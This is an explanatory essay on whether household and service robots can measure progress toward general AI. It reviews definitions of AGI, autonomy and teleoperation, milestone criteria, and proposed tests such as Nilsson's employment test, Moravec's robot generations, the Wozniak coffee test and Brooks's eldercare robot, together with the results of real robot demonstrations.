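# Household and service robots as a test of progress toward general machine capability

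## What counts as a test of general machine capability

A household robot does physical chores in a home, such as picking up laundry or loading a dishwasher. Since the 2000s, researchers and engineers have proposed using such robots to measure progress in artificial intelligence as a whole. They argue that homes vary so much, and contain so many odd objects, that a robot able to do useful work in an unfamiliar one would need something close to human-level intelligence. People have made similar claims about vehicles that cross open terrain without a driver and robots that keep people company. If these claims are right, progress in robotics indicates how near general AI is, but otherwise a robot's ability to fold shirts is little evidence of anything beyond that task.

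### General capability and human-level AI

*General capability* is the ability to do a wide range of tasks, including new ones, without anyone rebuilding or reprogramming the machine for each. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), a narrow AI system typically needs some human reprogramming when its context changes even a little, whereas a generally intelligent one should cope with situations quite different from those its makers anticipated. In many homes, a dishwasher, a washing machine and a robot vacuum cleaner together do a fair share of the housework, but nobody would call the collection generally capable. The forecasting site Metaculus applies the same standard in a question on when general AI will arrive, counting only a single system applicable to many problems and not a bundle of specialised sub-systems.

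Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system whose general capability is roughly at the human level; "general AI" and "human-level AI" mean much the same. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares nine definitions and proposes rating AI systems by performance (how well they do a task compared with people) and generality (how many tasks they do that well). Its generality scale has only two levels, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this and proposed five levels, the highest being a system that can do every human cognitive task. Robots also need intermediate levels, because a machine that did six chores in any home would be far more general than a vacuum cleaner but still far less general than a person.

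The term "human-level" also doesn't specify which humans to compare a machine with. Morris and colleagues define a "competent" AGI as one that performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education and reporting the percentage of them that a system outperforms. The choice of comparison group matters less for housework than for calculus, because most adults can do household tasks such as clearing a table.

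### Whether physical work is part of the definition

Definitions of AGI differ on whether physical tasks count, and this affects what a robot could prove. Mark Gubrud, who used the term in 1997, wrote of systems usable in almost any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence, which on a natural reading includes factory work. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus included competent cooking in an arbitrary kitchen among his five tasks for AGI. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work" without specifying whether that includes physical work such as plumbing. Morris and colleagues guess that it does not, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021.

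Morris and colleagues leave physical work out of their framework, holding that physical ability makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for AGI. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critique of how researchers define general AI, says this choice is unexplained and argues that ranking mental work above physical work is a value judgement. The criticism has some force. Morris and colleagues remark that AI's physical capabilities seem to lag behind the rest, but that describes the state of robotics and is hardly a reason to leave physical work out.

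Hendrycks and colleagues offer a better reason. They deliberately exclude motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and motors. A system could therefore score 100% on their scale without ever having held a cup. Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, take an intermediate position. They list motor control among the abilities to expect of a generally intelligent system but don't treat touch in detail, though they acknowledge it could be highly useful to a machine that helps with cooking. Three of them (Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg) also co-wrote the earlier framework that made physical ability optional, so the question is open even within one research group.

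### Three kinds of machine, and the jobs inside them

*Embodied AI* is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a body. *Embodied AI in Action* (2026) defines it in nearly the same way. Other papers use the term more broadly. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) includes agents with only a virtual form, and *Physical AI* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, includes agents that exist only in simulation and reserves "physical AI" for systems that intervene in the real world. The difference matters for chores because a programmer can restore a simulated kitchen to its last saved state after a plate is dropped, while in a real kitchen someone has to clean up the pieces.

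The bodies vary a great deal. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) lists autonomous vehicles, drones, industrial robots, four-legged robots and humanoids, and considers humanoids especially well suited to places that people built for themselves. The proposals for testing general capability concern three groups of machines:

- **Household and service robots.** A *service robot* does useful work for people outside factory production, in homes or in businesses, so a household robot is one sort of service robot. Much of the difficulty lies in *manipulation*, which means grasping, moving and using objects, as distinct from moving the robot itself about.
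- **Vehicles that cross terrain by themselves.** These have to read the ground ahead and choose a route over it. They rarely need to handle anything, and for the most part a good run is one in which the vehicle touches nothing but the ground.
- **Companion robots.** Their main purpose is company, conversation or emotional support. Some hardly move at all, and what makes the work hard is the person in front of them.

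All of these machines have to perceive, decide and move. For a robot clearing a table after dinner, perceiving means turning camera images and touch readings into facts about the table, such as where the wine glass stands, whether there is still wine in it, and whether the napkin is cloth or paper. Deciding means choosing what to pick up first and what belongs in the bin, and judging whether the guest still sitting there has finished. Moving means driving the motors so that the gripper holds the stem of the glass securely without snapping it.

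The three jobs run in a loop because the robot's actions change what it can see. Its arm blocks the camera as it reaches, and lifting a plate reveals a fork underneath. The Shanghai team point out that a correct estimate may be useless for control if it arrives too late. They also distinguish describing an action from doing it. An AI system may correctly explain how to pick up a glass and still be unable to estimate its mass, detect that it has begun to slip, or adjust its grip. A chatbot's fluent account of how to clear a table is therefore weak evidence that it could control a robot that does it. It is still some evidence, because models trained on text and video do learn useful regularities about the physical world. The Shanghai team treat it as unresolved whether that knowledge supports reliable action once the objects and surroundings change.

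### Who is doing the work

A photograph of a table cleared by a robot doesn't show whether a person was controlling the robot. Under full *autonomy*, the robot does all the perceiving, deciding and moving, from the instruction to the end of the task. In *teleoperation*, a person controls the robot from a distance. The operator, who may wear a headset, looks through the robot's cameras, decides what to pick up, and moves a pair of hand controllers that the robot's arms follow.

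Many arrangements fall between full autonomy and full remote control. A robot might clear the plates by itself but stop at the wine glass, so an operator takes over for twenty seconds, sets the glass on the tray and hands back control. This is an *intervention*, a moment when a person takes over from, corrects or rescues a robot that was acting by itself. A researcher who nudges a plate within the robot's reach has also intervened, even without a remote link. In another arrangement, a person clicks on each object in turn and the robot works out how to reach and grip it. The robot handles the movement autonomously, but the person has made most of the decisions.

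A teleoperated success shows that the robot's arms, grippers and cameras are good enough for the chore, but it is almost no evidence of what the AI can do. Morris and colleagues place general computing that relies on people in the loop at level zero, "No AI", and a robot that a person steers throughout would seem to belong there too. Teleoperation also partly addresses the concern of Hendrycks and colleagues that a test meant to measure a machine's mind may measure its motors instead. If a person steering the same robot succeeds at a chore where the software fails, the hardware is probably not to blame.

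For the mixed cases, a success rate means little without a count of interventions. A robot that succeeds at nine tables out of ten may have worked alone all evening, or an operator may have rescued it at every table. It also matters whether the robot asked for help. Morris and colleagues treat knowing when to ask for assistance as one of the abilities that generality requires, so a robot that stops and asks about a cracked bowl shows an ability that it doesn't show when a supervisor has to grab the bowl. Supervision doesn't prove that a robot needs it, since a cautious company may keep an operator watching a machine that could manage alone.

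*Toward Embodied AGI* (Wang and Sun, 2025) proposes a five-level scale that takes human involvement into account and is modelled on the levels of automated driving. A level 1 robot helps with a few elementary tasks, and a level 5 robot does all tasks with no human intervention. The paper places the robots of 2025 between levels 1 and 2.

A robot could clear one familiar table perfectly every night for a year, without human help, and still be a long way from general capability. It would also need to show *transfer*, which is success with homes, objects or tasks that were absent from its training. Clearing a new set of glasses would be a small step, clearing a table in a stranger's dining room a bigger one, and setting the table, after training only in clearing, bigger again. Reports of "generalisation" can refer to any of these steps, though some are more impressive than others.

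### What makes a milestone useful

A *milestone* is an observable achievement that someone proposes in advance as a mark of progress toward a larger goal. Otherwise, people could call any impressive video a milestone after seeing it.

Burnell and colleagues set out further requirements for cognitive tests, most of which also apply to tests of household robots. Developers should not see the test items beforehand, an independent party should audit both the tasks and the results, and people should attempt the same tasks under the same conditions. They also warn that a system's results can vary widely when it repeats a task. This suggests testing a household robot many times, in a home where nobody has trained it, with a scorer independent of the manufacturer. Without such precautions, developers can build a *narrow solution*, meaning a device or program that meets the wording of a test without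 the general capability the test was meant to detect. A robot rehearsed for weeks on one table with one set of crockery would be an example.

Morris and colleagues want tests to use tasks that people value in real life, even when these are awkward to score. Chores do well on this criterion too, since most people value a clean kitchen. Morris and colleagues also argue that a test should require only a demonstration of ability, not widespread use, because law, cost and public acceptance can all hold back a machine that works. So the absence of robots from most homes would not by itself settle what robots can do.

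Chores are much less useful for diagnosing why a robot fails. A robot that leaves half the dishes behind may have failed to see them, plan the task, or grip them. For this reason, Burnell and colleagues want tests that isolate one faculty at a time. Hendrycks and colleagues distrust broad tasks because a system may compensate for a missing ability with a strength elsewhere. Yet Burnell and colleagues also insist that tests of separate faculties cannot replace trying a system on the actual job. To find out whether a robot's abilities work together, someone has to test it on a whole chore, such as clearing a table.

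### Necessary, sufficient, or merely evidence

An achievement is a *necessary* condition for general AI if general AI would imply it, so failure to reach it rules general AI out. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes a claim of this form from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, that real human-level AI would necessarily imply that machines could do most of the tasks people perform for pay. This claim underlies his employment test, which measures AI by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Morris and colleagues reason similarly about cognitive tasks. In their view, a system is not an AGI if there are some cognitive tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot.

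Whether housework is necessary in this sense depends on the definition of general AI. If general AI includes physical work, a system that cannot clear a table, even with adequate hardware, does not qualify. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, general AI could exist in a data centre even if no robot could clear a table. Some disputes about robots and general AI are about which definition to use, and no experiment will resolve them.

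An achievement is a *sufficient* condition if it would imply general AI. Convincing examples are scarce, and no single chore comes close to being one. Marcus's five tasks include a kitchen task related to the coffee test, in which a robot enters an unfamiliar home and makes coffee. Morris and colleagues write that failing some of the five may show that a system is not an AGI, but that it is unclear whether passing them is enough. The nearest thing to a sufficient condition in their account is passing the great majority of a broad set of tasks to which the testers keep adding new ones, and they accept even that only for practical purposes.

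Most robot milestones are neither necessary nor sufficient. They are *evidence*, and the standard measure of its strength is the likelihood ratio:

P(observation | hypothesis) / P(observation | not hypothesis)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an achievement if the robot has general capability, divided by its probability if the robot does not. A ratio above 1 favours the hypothesis that the robot has general capability, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. If an achievement is sufficient to prove general capability, the second probability is zero, because the achievement could not occur without it. That probability is higher when a narrow solution could produce the same result. A company's robot is quite likely to clear a table in the company's demonstration kitchen whether or not it has general capability, so the ratio is close to 1. A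 robot without general capability would be much less likely to do the same in a house that a sceptic picked that morning.

Using the formula also requires stating the hypothesis precisely. "This robot has general capability" and "general AI will arrive within ten years" are different hypotheses, and a robot clearing a table may be strong evidence about one but almost no evidence about the other.

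## The robot tests that have been proposed

### From conversation to bodies

Most robot tests of general capability began as replies to the Turing test, which doesn't require a robot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question of whether a machine can think in 1950 with the question of whether a machine could be linguistically indistinguishable from a person. In the test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and the machine does well if the judge can't reliably tell them apart.

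In the same paper, Turing suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing an adult mind directly. Later robot researchers took up this idea. Turing thought it worth trying to give the machine good sense organs and teach it English much as people teach a child, though he noted that without legs it could not go out and fill the coal scuttle.

Turing's child machine was a way of building AI and had no pass condition. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2011) turned the idea into something closer to a test. One proposal in this roadmap, which grew out of a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009, is a preschool for robots, with a table of blocks, chests of balls and a circle of chairs for conversation. In one task, a teacher moves the robot's body into a pose, and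 the robot must return to standing and then repeat the pose. In another, someone asks the robot about moments when it received an unusually large or small reward, which it should remember better than ordinary moments. The group liked the preschool because a small child's activities mix perception, movement, talk and problem-solving, and because psychologists already have many tests for children.

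Critics of Turing's test had long complained that it relied too heavily on language and lacked grounding in the physical world, as Cohen (2005) notes in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* Around 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed the *Total Turing Test* to address this by adding bodily performance to conversation. To pass, a robot must do what people can do among objects and other people, so well that nobody can tell it from a person by its behaviour. For example, it would have to be able to find a tea towel in the laundry and dry a glass with it, as well as talk about tea towels.

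Harnad reasoned that people judge one another's minds by everything they do, so machines should be judged the same way. He also doubted that words could mean anything to a system with no sensory contact with the things they refer to. His test is very demanding, but it gives an examiner little guidance. It specifies no tasks, and a judge could always add another.

### Nilsson's employment test

Nilsson's employment test gives the examiner a list of jobs. He proposed it in a 2005 article, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, and the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, reproduces the central passage. To pass, AI programs must be able to perform the jobs that people ordinarily perform. Short of a pass, progress is a fraction:

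progress = jobs that machines can do acceptably / all jobs on the list

Nilsson argued that machines with human-level intelligence should be able to do many of the things people do, including paid jobs. He expected some colleagues to protest that this test was far too difficult. He replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, given that humans do all of those jobs.

The list of jobs in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, a set of lecture slides by Nilsson (2008), comes from America's Job Bank, an online catalogue of more than 1,500 jobs. His sample of 22 includes maid, dishwasher, home health aide and roofer's helper, as well as paralegal, geographer and marriage counsellor. On a rough count, eight of the 22 are mainly manual and another eight are desk jobs that someone could do remotely. A robot that did only the manual jobs and a program that did only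 the desk jobs would each score about 36%, despite having almost no abilities in common. The overall fraction of jobs done is therefore a poor guide to what household robots can do unless results for the manual jobs are also reported separately.

Later in the article, Nilsson changed the test to ask whether machines could automate jobs, whether or not employers had actually automated them, according to *What is AGI?* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He did so partly because many present-day jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did. MIRI, a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, suggested that examiners agree on a list of economically important jobs and write a vocational exam for each, modelled on the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. MIRI conceded that this was a little unfair, since probably no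 human could pass the exams for a long list of jobs, but argued that a general AI could train itself much faster than a person.

Examiners also need to define "acceptably" carefully for domestic work. A dishwashing machine does most of the washing, but a person employed as a dishwasher also scrapes the plates, loads the racks and notices lipstick left on a glass. The machine already scores well if examiners count tasks, but it scores nothing if they count whole jobs, as Nilsson did.

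A larger difficulty is that the fraction doesn't depend on how many machines do the work. Manufacturers could raise it every year by building a separate device for each job, without any of those devices having general capability. Nilsson dealt with this by recommending a research strategy. In a passage that Adams and colleagues quote, he argued for building "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of thousands of jobs, rather than special-purpose systems. Such a system would start with a minimal, though still extensive, set of built-in abilities, including the ability to learn. This is close to Turing's child machine, which Nilsson classed under educating simple programs. In 2008 he listed that as one of six approaches AI had tried, and told his audience they would have to wait and see which succeeded.

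The preference for teachable systems is thus separate from the pass condition. Anyone using the employment test to measure general capability would have to add it to that condition, for instance by counting only the jobs that a single system can learn to do.

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) quotes Nilsson's claim about automating paid work and raises a different worry, that AI may concentrate wealth and power if it replaces workers when it could have made them more productive. That is a good reason to hesitate before making a high score the goal of research, but it doesn't make the score a worse measure of what machines can do.

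### Moravec's generations of robots

Nilsson ended his 2008 lecture with a chart, credited to the AI researcher Peter Hart, that compares AI to younger and younger people as AI advances. The chart has AI reaching the level of a 40-year-old diagnostician in 1970, a 20-year-old hot-rod driver in 2005, and a ten-year-old child at a date marked only with question marks. In 2003, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had estimated arrival dates for a sequence of increasingly capable general-purpose service robots, comparing each with an animal.

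He based the schedule on computing power, which he measured in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). His calculation began with the retina, the layer of light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye:

1. The human retina reports on about a million regions of an image, ten times a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
2. A robot vision program needs a few hundred instructions for each similar detection, so matching the retina takes more than 1,000 MIPS.
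3. Scaling up by the weight of nerve tissue gives about 50,000 MIPS per gram, and therefore nearly 100 million MIPS for a 1,500-gram human brain.

Moravec called the third step risky, and it is, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per gram as the retina. He then assumed that computers would keep improving at roughly their recent pace. He gave some of his dates as a number of years from 2003, and these appear below as calendar years.

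| Robot | Animal comparison | Expected date | What it should be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile utility robot | Guppy, 1,000 MIPS | Before about 2013 | Find its way reliably through unfamiliar buildings |
| First-generation universal robot | Lizard, 10,000 MIPS | Perhaps 2020 | Run programs for almost any simple chore |
| Second generation | Mouse, 300,000 MIPS | About 2033 | Adapt, and learn from reward and punishment |
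| Third generation | Monkey, 10 million MIPS | About 2043 | Rehearse tasks in a mental simulation of objects and people |
| Fourth generation | Human, 300 million MIPS | About 2053 | Form abstract ideas and generalise |

Moravec's guppy forecast was fairly accurate, at least for homes. He described small vacuum cleaners that would learn their way around a house, recharge themselves and empty their own dust containers at a docking station. In the 2010s, companies sold vacuum cleaners that map a home, and later in the decade they added docks that empty the dust containers.

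The lizard forecast was wrong. No robot on sale in 2020 could do nearly every simple chore, and Wang and Sun place even the robots of 2025 near the bottom of their five-level scale. A shortage of computing power can't explain this, since a high-end graphics card sold in 2020 could do tens of trillions of arithmetic operations a second, more than a thousand times what Moravec had allotted to the lizard. Moravec counted instructions rather than arithmetic operations, but the gap is far too large for that difference to matter. Engineers still lacked the software, the training data, and robot hands good enough for the work.

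The abilities also arrived in a different order from the one Moravec predicted. He expected the first universal robots to follow fixed programs and handle only situations their programmers had foreseen, with learning to come later and abstract reasoning last. Instead, engineers were training robots from examples well before any robot could do general housework, and language models could discuss abstract questions before a robot could tidy an ordinary kitchen. In Moravec's account, abstract reasoning is built on physical understanding, so the lizard stage has to come before the human one. If reasoning can develop largely without housework, the stages are less useful as milestones, because a delay at the lizard stage is little help in predicting when human-level reasoning will arrive. The mismatch is more striking given Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and movement are harder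 for computers than reasoning.

Moravec had better grounds for his claims about reliability. He had just co-founded a company, Seegrid, to sell self-navigating carts, which gave him a commercial interest in optimism but also some knowledge of customers. In his experience, they rejected robots that worked flawlessly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or rolled over an employee's foot. They would tolerate about one day of failure after six months of good service. A single success on camera is little evidence that a robot meets that standard.

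### The coffee test

The coffee test comes from an interview with Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, published in the magazine *PC World* in July 2007. Wozniak doubted that any robot would ever make coffee in a home it had never seen before. Two months later, *Apple Co-Founder Looks to Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (Vizard, 2007) reported that he nevertheless hoped ordinary users would one day program robots as easily as they program personal computers.

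Adams and colleagues turned his remark into a protocol called the Wozniak test. The robot starts at the front door of a typical house or apartment. It has to find the bell or knocker, or just knock, then explain itself to whoever answers and wait to be invited in. The householder has agreed to the test but has no other connection with the team and no special knowledge of AI or robotics. Once inside, the robot finds the kitchen, locates the coffee and the equipment, makes coffee the way the householder likes it, and serves it in a different room. Nobody may physically help the robot, but it may ask questions, and sometimes has to, since it can't otherwise know how the householder takes their coffee.

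A list of example tasks adds several demands. The robot must understand a gesture toward the kitchen and know whether to go ahead or follow its host. It must avoid people, walls, furniture and pets. It should respond appropriately if it has knocked on the wrong door, or if the householder is out or doesn't want to let it in. It must also cope with incomplete equipment, for instance by knowing that a drip pot works without its lid but a percolator doesn't. The group suggest that it could work this out by simulating the physics or by generalising from pots it has seen.

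Their main argument for the test is that the robot has to combine these abilities. Researchers normally study vision, speech, planning and grasping separately, and they prepare the problem before giving it to the machine. In a stranger's house, nobody has done that preparation. A robot that finds the coffee tin empty has to realise that this is a problem, decide whether to search another cupboard or ask, and change its plan. Adams and colleagues therefore consider the task demanding enough to serve as the equivalent of the Turing test for AI with a body.

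They also claim that after a week of being shown how to make coffee and practising in various homes, a ten-year-old could do it in the vast majority of homes. They think the test would be extremely hard to cheat. Engineers could give a robot a database of every coffee maker on the market, but the group argue that scripting the movements for every combination of machine, worktop and coffee container would cost too much. In their view, the only economical approach is to build a robot that can learn, and such a robot could learn similar chores as well. They give no cost estimate, and whether a narrow solution is impractical depends on how much the equipment in homes varies.

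The comparison with a ten-year-old is useful because it implies a pass mark, which the protocol lacks. The protocol doesn't specify how many homes the robot must visit, how long it may take, or how many cups it may break, and a single success would be weak evidence that it can succeed in "the vast majority of homes". If a robot has no failures in *n* independently chosen homes, its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Thirty homes without a failure would therefore support a claim of roughly 90% reliability.

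MIRI quotes a shorter version from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who also worked on the roadmap, and his colleagues. In it, the robot goes into an average American house and works out how to make coffee, including what the buttons on the machine do. This version leaves out the front door, the conversation and the serving, so a robot could pass it and still fail the full protocol. Goertzel also proposed a test in which a robot would enrol at a university, attend classes as people do and earn a degree. MIRI guessed that this would be harder than making coffee and easier than Nilsson's employment test.

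Adams and colleagues also set a goal beyond making coffee. They describe the Wozniak test as a single special case of the employment test, and they label the endpoint of their map of human-level AI with Nilsson's name. A single chore, however well the robot does it, covers only part of their broad list of human competencies. They would count good results on tasks covering half of that list, across several different scenarios, as very substantial progress, and results covering 90% as almost there.

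### Robots that have made coffee

*AI: how close are we?*, an early assessment from the Foresight Institute, doubted that Mahru-Z, a Korean humanoid, or PR2, a wheeled two-armed robot from the American company Willow Garage, could come close to passing. It predicted that robots would become usable in about another decade and skilful in the decade after that.

Making coffee with a robot is easy if engineers control the surroundings. Robot arms in coffee kiosks have sold drinks for years, but they are a narrow solution that relies on cups and machines fixed in known positions. In January 2024 the American company Figure released a video of its humanoid robot putting a pod into a coffee machine on the company's own premises and starting it. In November 2025 another American company, Physical Intelligence, reported that its robot could make espresso drinks on a professional machine for hours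 at a time. This is better evidence of reliability than Figure's video, but the robot had practised on the equipment.

A robot arm at the University of Edinburgh came closer to the spirit of the test. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* (2025), the arm has seven movable joints and begins by interpreting a verbal instruction and analysing its surroundings. It then looks for a mug, working out how to open drawers with mechanisms it has never encountered, and mixes coffee from a jar with water from a kettle. If someone bumps or moves the mug, it adjusts. Compared with the full protocol, it did the following:

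| What the protocol requires | What the Edinburgh robot did |
|---|---|
| A typical home whose owner has no link with the team | Worked in a busy kitchen; the university mentions no outside householder |
| Find the bell or knock, explain itself, and enter when invited | Not part of the demonstration |
| Find the kitchen | Not part of the demonstration, which took place in a kitchen |
| Locate the coffee and equipment | Partly met: it searched unfamiliar drawers for a mug |
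| Make coffee to the householder's taste | Used a set ratio of coffee to water |
| Ask questions where necessary | Followed verbal instructions; the university describes no questions from the robot |
| Serve the coffee in another room | Not part of the demonstration |
| No physical help | Doubtful: in the university's photograph, a person holds the cup while the robot pours |

Opening the drawers is the most impressive part, since handling an unfamiliar mechanism is real transfer. The coffee was simpler to make than it could be under the test. With a jar and a kettle, the robot didn't have to work out how to use a stranger's espresso machine, which is the main challenge in Goertzel's shorter version. It also didn't have to find out what anyone wanted to drink.

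None of these machines started at a stranger's front door, so none attempted the whole test. A convincing claim to have passed would need independently chosen homes, a count of interventions, and an uncut recording from the doorbell to the served cup. It would also have to settle whether remote control is allowed. Adams and colleagues forbid physical assistance but don't mention remote control, so a robot steered by an operator in another city would arguably stay within their wording, even though a teleoperated success reveals almost nothing about the AI.

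### Brooks's eldercare worker

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that created the Roomba vacuum cleaner, proposed a much longer job in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test* (2018). He imagines a robot permanently assigned to the home of an old man who wants to keep living there as he becomes frailer. The robot provides physical help, not companionship, and should do the work as well as a person could be expected to in the same circumstances.

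Some of the robot's duties are ordinary housework. It tidies up, which requires knowing to put a used tissue from the floor in the bin, but not a sock. It fetches things from high kitchen shelves, and may eventually cook and judge what Rodney should eat. For this work, the robot must recognise objects and also know what people want done with them.

The physical work becomes more delicate as Rodney declines. At first the robot watches whether he is steady in the bathroom and coaches him aloud. Later it supports him, helps him on and off the toilet, and perhaps wipes him. It also helps him in and out of bed. Brooks singles out this task because people who can no longer do it alone often have to leave home. A robot that did only this, twice a day, might delay the move for years. Lifting a person is harder than lifting a box of the same weight, because the person may be confused, may move unexpectedly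 and bruises easily. The robot and the person can usually make lifting easier by talking to each other, but talking also becomes harder as Rodney declines.

Much of the list is social, even though the robot isn't meant as a companion. It has to tell family from friends, delivery drivers and people who shouldn't come in, often from a glimpse. It might quietly warn Rodney's daughter that he is cranky today and explain why, but tell other visitors less. When he starts forgetting nouns, it must work out what he means by "the red thing over there". It has to judge when encouraging him to do something for himself is good for him and when it is unkind. It also has to live with him for ten or twenty years without becoming annoying. Brooks compares a bad robot to his bank's cash machine, which still offers him Spanish at every visit after more than thirty years.

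The robot may notice that Rodney's pyjamas are wet when it helps him out of bed, and Rodney may ask it not to tell his children or his doctor. Brooks expects early robots to apply fixed rules to such requests and to seem rigid, even inhuman. He would want a human-level robot to weigh Rodney's privacy against his health and to be able to explain its decision.

Brooks proposed the eldercare job as a replacement for the Turing test because crude chatbots had done well on that test. He argued that success in eldercare would guarantee a much more general competence. This is plausible, because a robot holding a man halfway out of bed can't avoid what it doesn't understand the way a chatbot can by changing the subject. But Brooks did not claim that general intelligence needs a body. His second test, designing a hospital dialysis ward as if nobody had ever built one, is for a planning system that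 needs no body. He added that he could equally well have chosen other occupations, since most human jobs are just as subtle. This brings his proposal close to Nilsson's.

The eldercare job is harder to use as a milestone than the coffee test. Brooks gives no scoring rule, and a full trial would last for years in one household. Researchers could test the tissue and sock tasks in an afternoon and practise lifting with a weighted dummy, but they couldn't responsibly let a robot lift a frail person until they had good evidence that it was safe.

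## Does housework require general intelligence?

The coffee test and the eldercare job both assume that a machine without broad abilities would fail. The Queensland Brain Institute, a neuroscience centre in Australia, gives much of the reasoning in an introduction to the coffee test. It holds that robots are already agile enough to bring people breakfast, but that the real world is too complex and variable for anyone to program them to do it, so they will have to learn. In full, the argument runs:

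1. Homes vary without limit.
2. No list of programmed routines can cover that variety.
3. A robot that succeeds in unfamiliar homes must therefore combine learning, common sense and planning.
4. Those abilities would serve for many other tasks too.
5. So a competent household robot is strong evidence of general capability.

The argument works better for a robot that does whatever a stranger asks than for one that does a single chore well.

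### How much homes vary

Kemp, Edsinger and Torres-Jara (2007), in *Challenges for Robot Manipulation*, asked why robots did well in factories but badly in homes. They wrote that even the most sophisticated robot of the time could not fetch a glass of water outside carefully controlled settings. Engineers decide the position and orientation of each part in a factory, but a glass in a home may be in a cupboard, behind a jug or in a child's hand.

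Still, homes have a lot in common. Factories make taps, plates and washing machines by the million, and builders put worktops at heights that suit most adults. The number of possible homes also overstates the difficulty. If a kitchen has twenty features, such as the type of tap and the catch on the cupboards, and each comes in five forms, there are 5^20, or about 95 trillion, possible kitchens. But a robot that can deal with each feature separately needs only 100 routines (20 × 5).

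A list of routines can't handle the variety of housework when features of a home interact. A robot may have one routine for opening a low cupboard and another for lifting a pan, and still get stuck when the pan is under a colander and a dog is asleep against the cupboard door. Householders' wishes also vary, so a pile of paper on the table may be rubbish in one home and a tax return in another.

### Changing the chore instead of solving it

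A person washing up looks at each item, works out what is stuck to it and scrubs accordingly. A dishwasher sprays everything in a sealed box with hot water and detergent, so it can clean a plate and a saucepan lid without distinguishing between them. Its designers removed the need for judgement from the washing, but left the scraping, loading and putting away to the householder.

The robot vacuum relies on a similar trick. It is a low, light disc that can harmlessly bump into a chair leg, so early models could clean a room by wandering and turning whenever they hit something. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) attributes robot vacuums' reliability to their fixed task. They can't climb stairs, and many owners pick up socks and cables before switching one on.

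Both machines are narrow solutions and counterexamples to the claim that varied homes require a learning machine. Engineers can sometimes choose a method that most of the variety doesn't affect. But they have to find a new method for each chore, and nobody sells a machine that collects laundry from bedroom floors or decides which leftovers have gone off.

In *Toward Better AI Milestones*, Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, proposes that a robot should have to do laundry, clean up or cook a meal in several randomly chosen homes. Neither the robot nor its developers may have seen the homes before, and the robot gets no more help than a house-sitter would need. These conditions are meant to avoid flukes he calls "degenerate solutions", such as a book that a simple program called Racter wrote in 1984, which he thinks nobody would have published had a person written it. Of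 all the milestones he proposed, he thought only this one and a university mathematics competition met all his criteria.

Testing a robot in a randomly chosen home prevents developers from fitting it to one layout or one washing machine. A robot vacuum could still pass if the chore were vacuuming, because it works in most homes. Leaving the chore unannounced rules out the vacuum. Ideally, the householder would choose the chore on the morning of the test, since a company could prepare for everything on a short published list. A new recipe is harder still, because the robot has to turn unfamiliar instructions into a sequence of actions and adapt if the house has no whisk.

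### Whether training on many homes reopens the gap

A randomly chosen home may contain little that is new to a robot that has trained in enough other homes. Some early successes in new homes also depended on lessons given there. *On Bringing Robots Home* (2023) reports an 81% success rate on 109 tasks in ten New York-area homes that had not contributed to the system's original training data, but the researchers first spent about five minutes demonstrating each task in the home where the robot would do it. Bajracharya, Borders and colleagues (2019), in *A Mobile Manipulation System for One-Shot Teaching of Complex Tasks in Homes*, needed only one demonstration, given in virtual reality. These are good results for teaching a robot a chore, but they provide little evidence about chores that nobody has demonstrated.

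Figure has since reported that its robot completed 56% of whole tasks in 30 unseen homes, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*. Figure ran the evaluation itself, but counted any attempt that needed a safety intervention as a failure.

If a robot trained in 100,000 kitchens then worked in nearly every kitchen in the country, it might be succeeding only because almost every new kitchen resembles one it has already seen. Testers could check by adding objects that didn't exist when training ended, such as a kettle with a new kind of lid, and measuring how far the success rate falls. If it barely falls, the robot can probably adapt, whereas a steep drop would suggest that it had merely seen most of what ordinary kitchens contain.

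### Learning, common sense and planning together

Long chores require several abilities to work together, partly because small errors add up. If a chore has 20 steps and a robot gets each one right 98% of the time, it completes the whole chore only 67% of the time (0.98^20). If it notices every failed step and can retry it once, with the same chance of success, it completes the chore about 99% of the time. In practice, a robot can't retry some steps, such as after smashing a glass, but noticing mistakes clearly helps a great deal.

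Stanford Magazine's *The Challenge at Hand* makes a similar point about a coffee run by a PR2, a two-armed robot from Willow Garage. Stanford researchers sent it to fetch a cup from a third-floor café in a campus building. It had to know the steps and detect when one had gone wrong. The robot succeeded, but the errand drew on more than a decade of work by at least a dozen collaborators. So engineers can combine the abilities needed for one errand in one building without producing a machine that could do most other errands.

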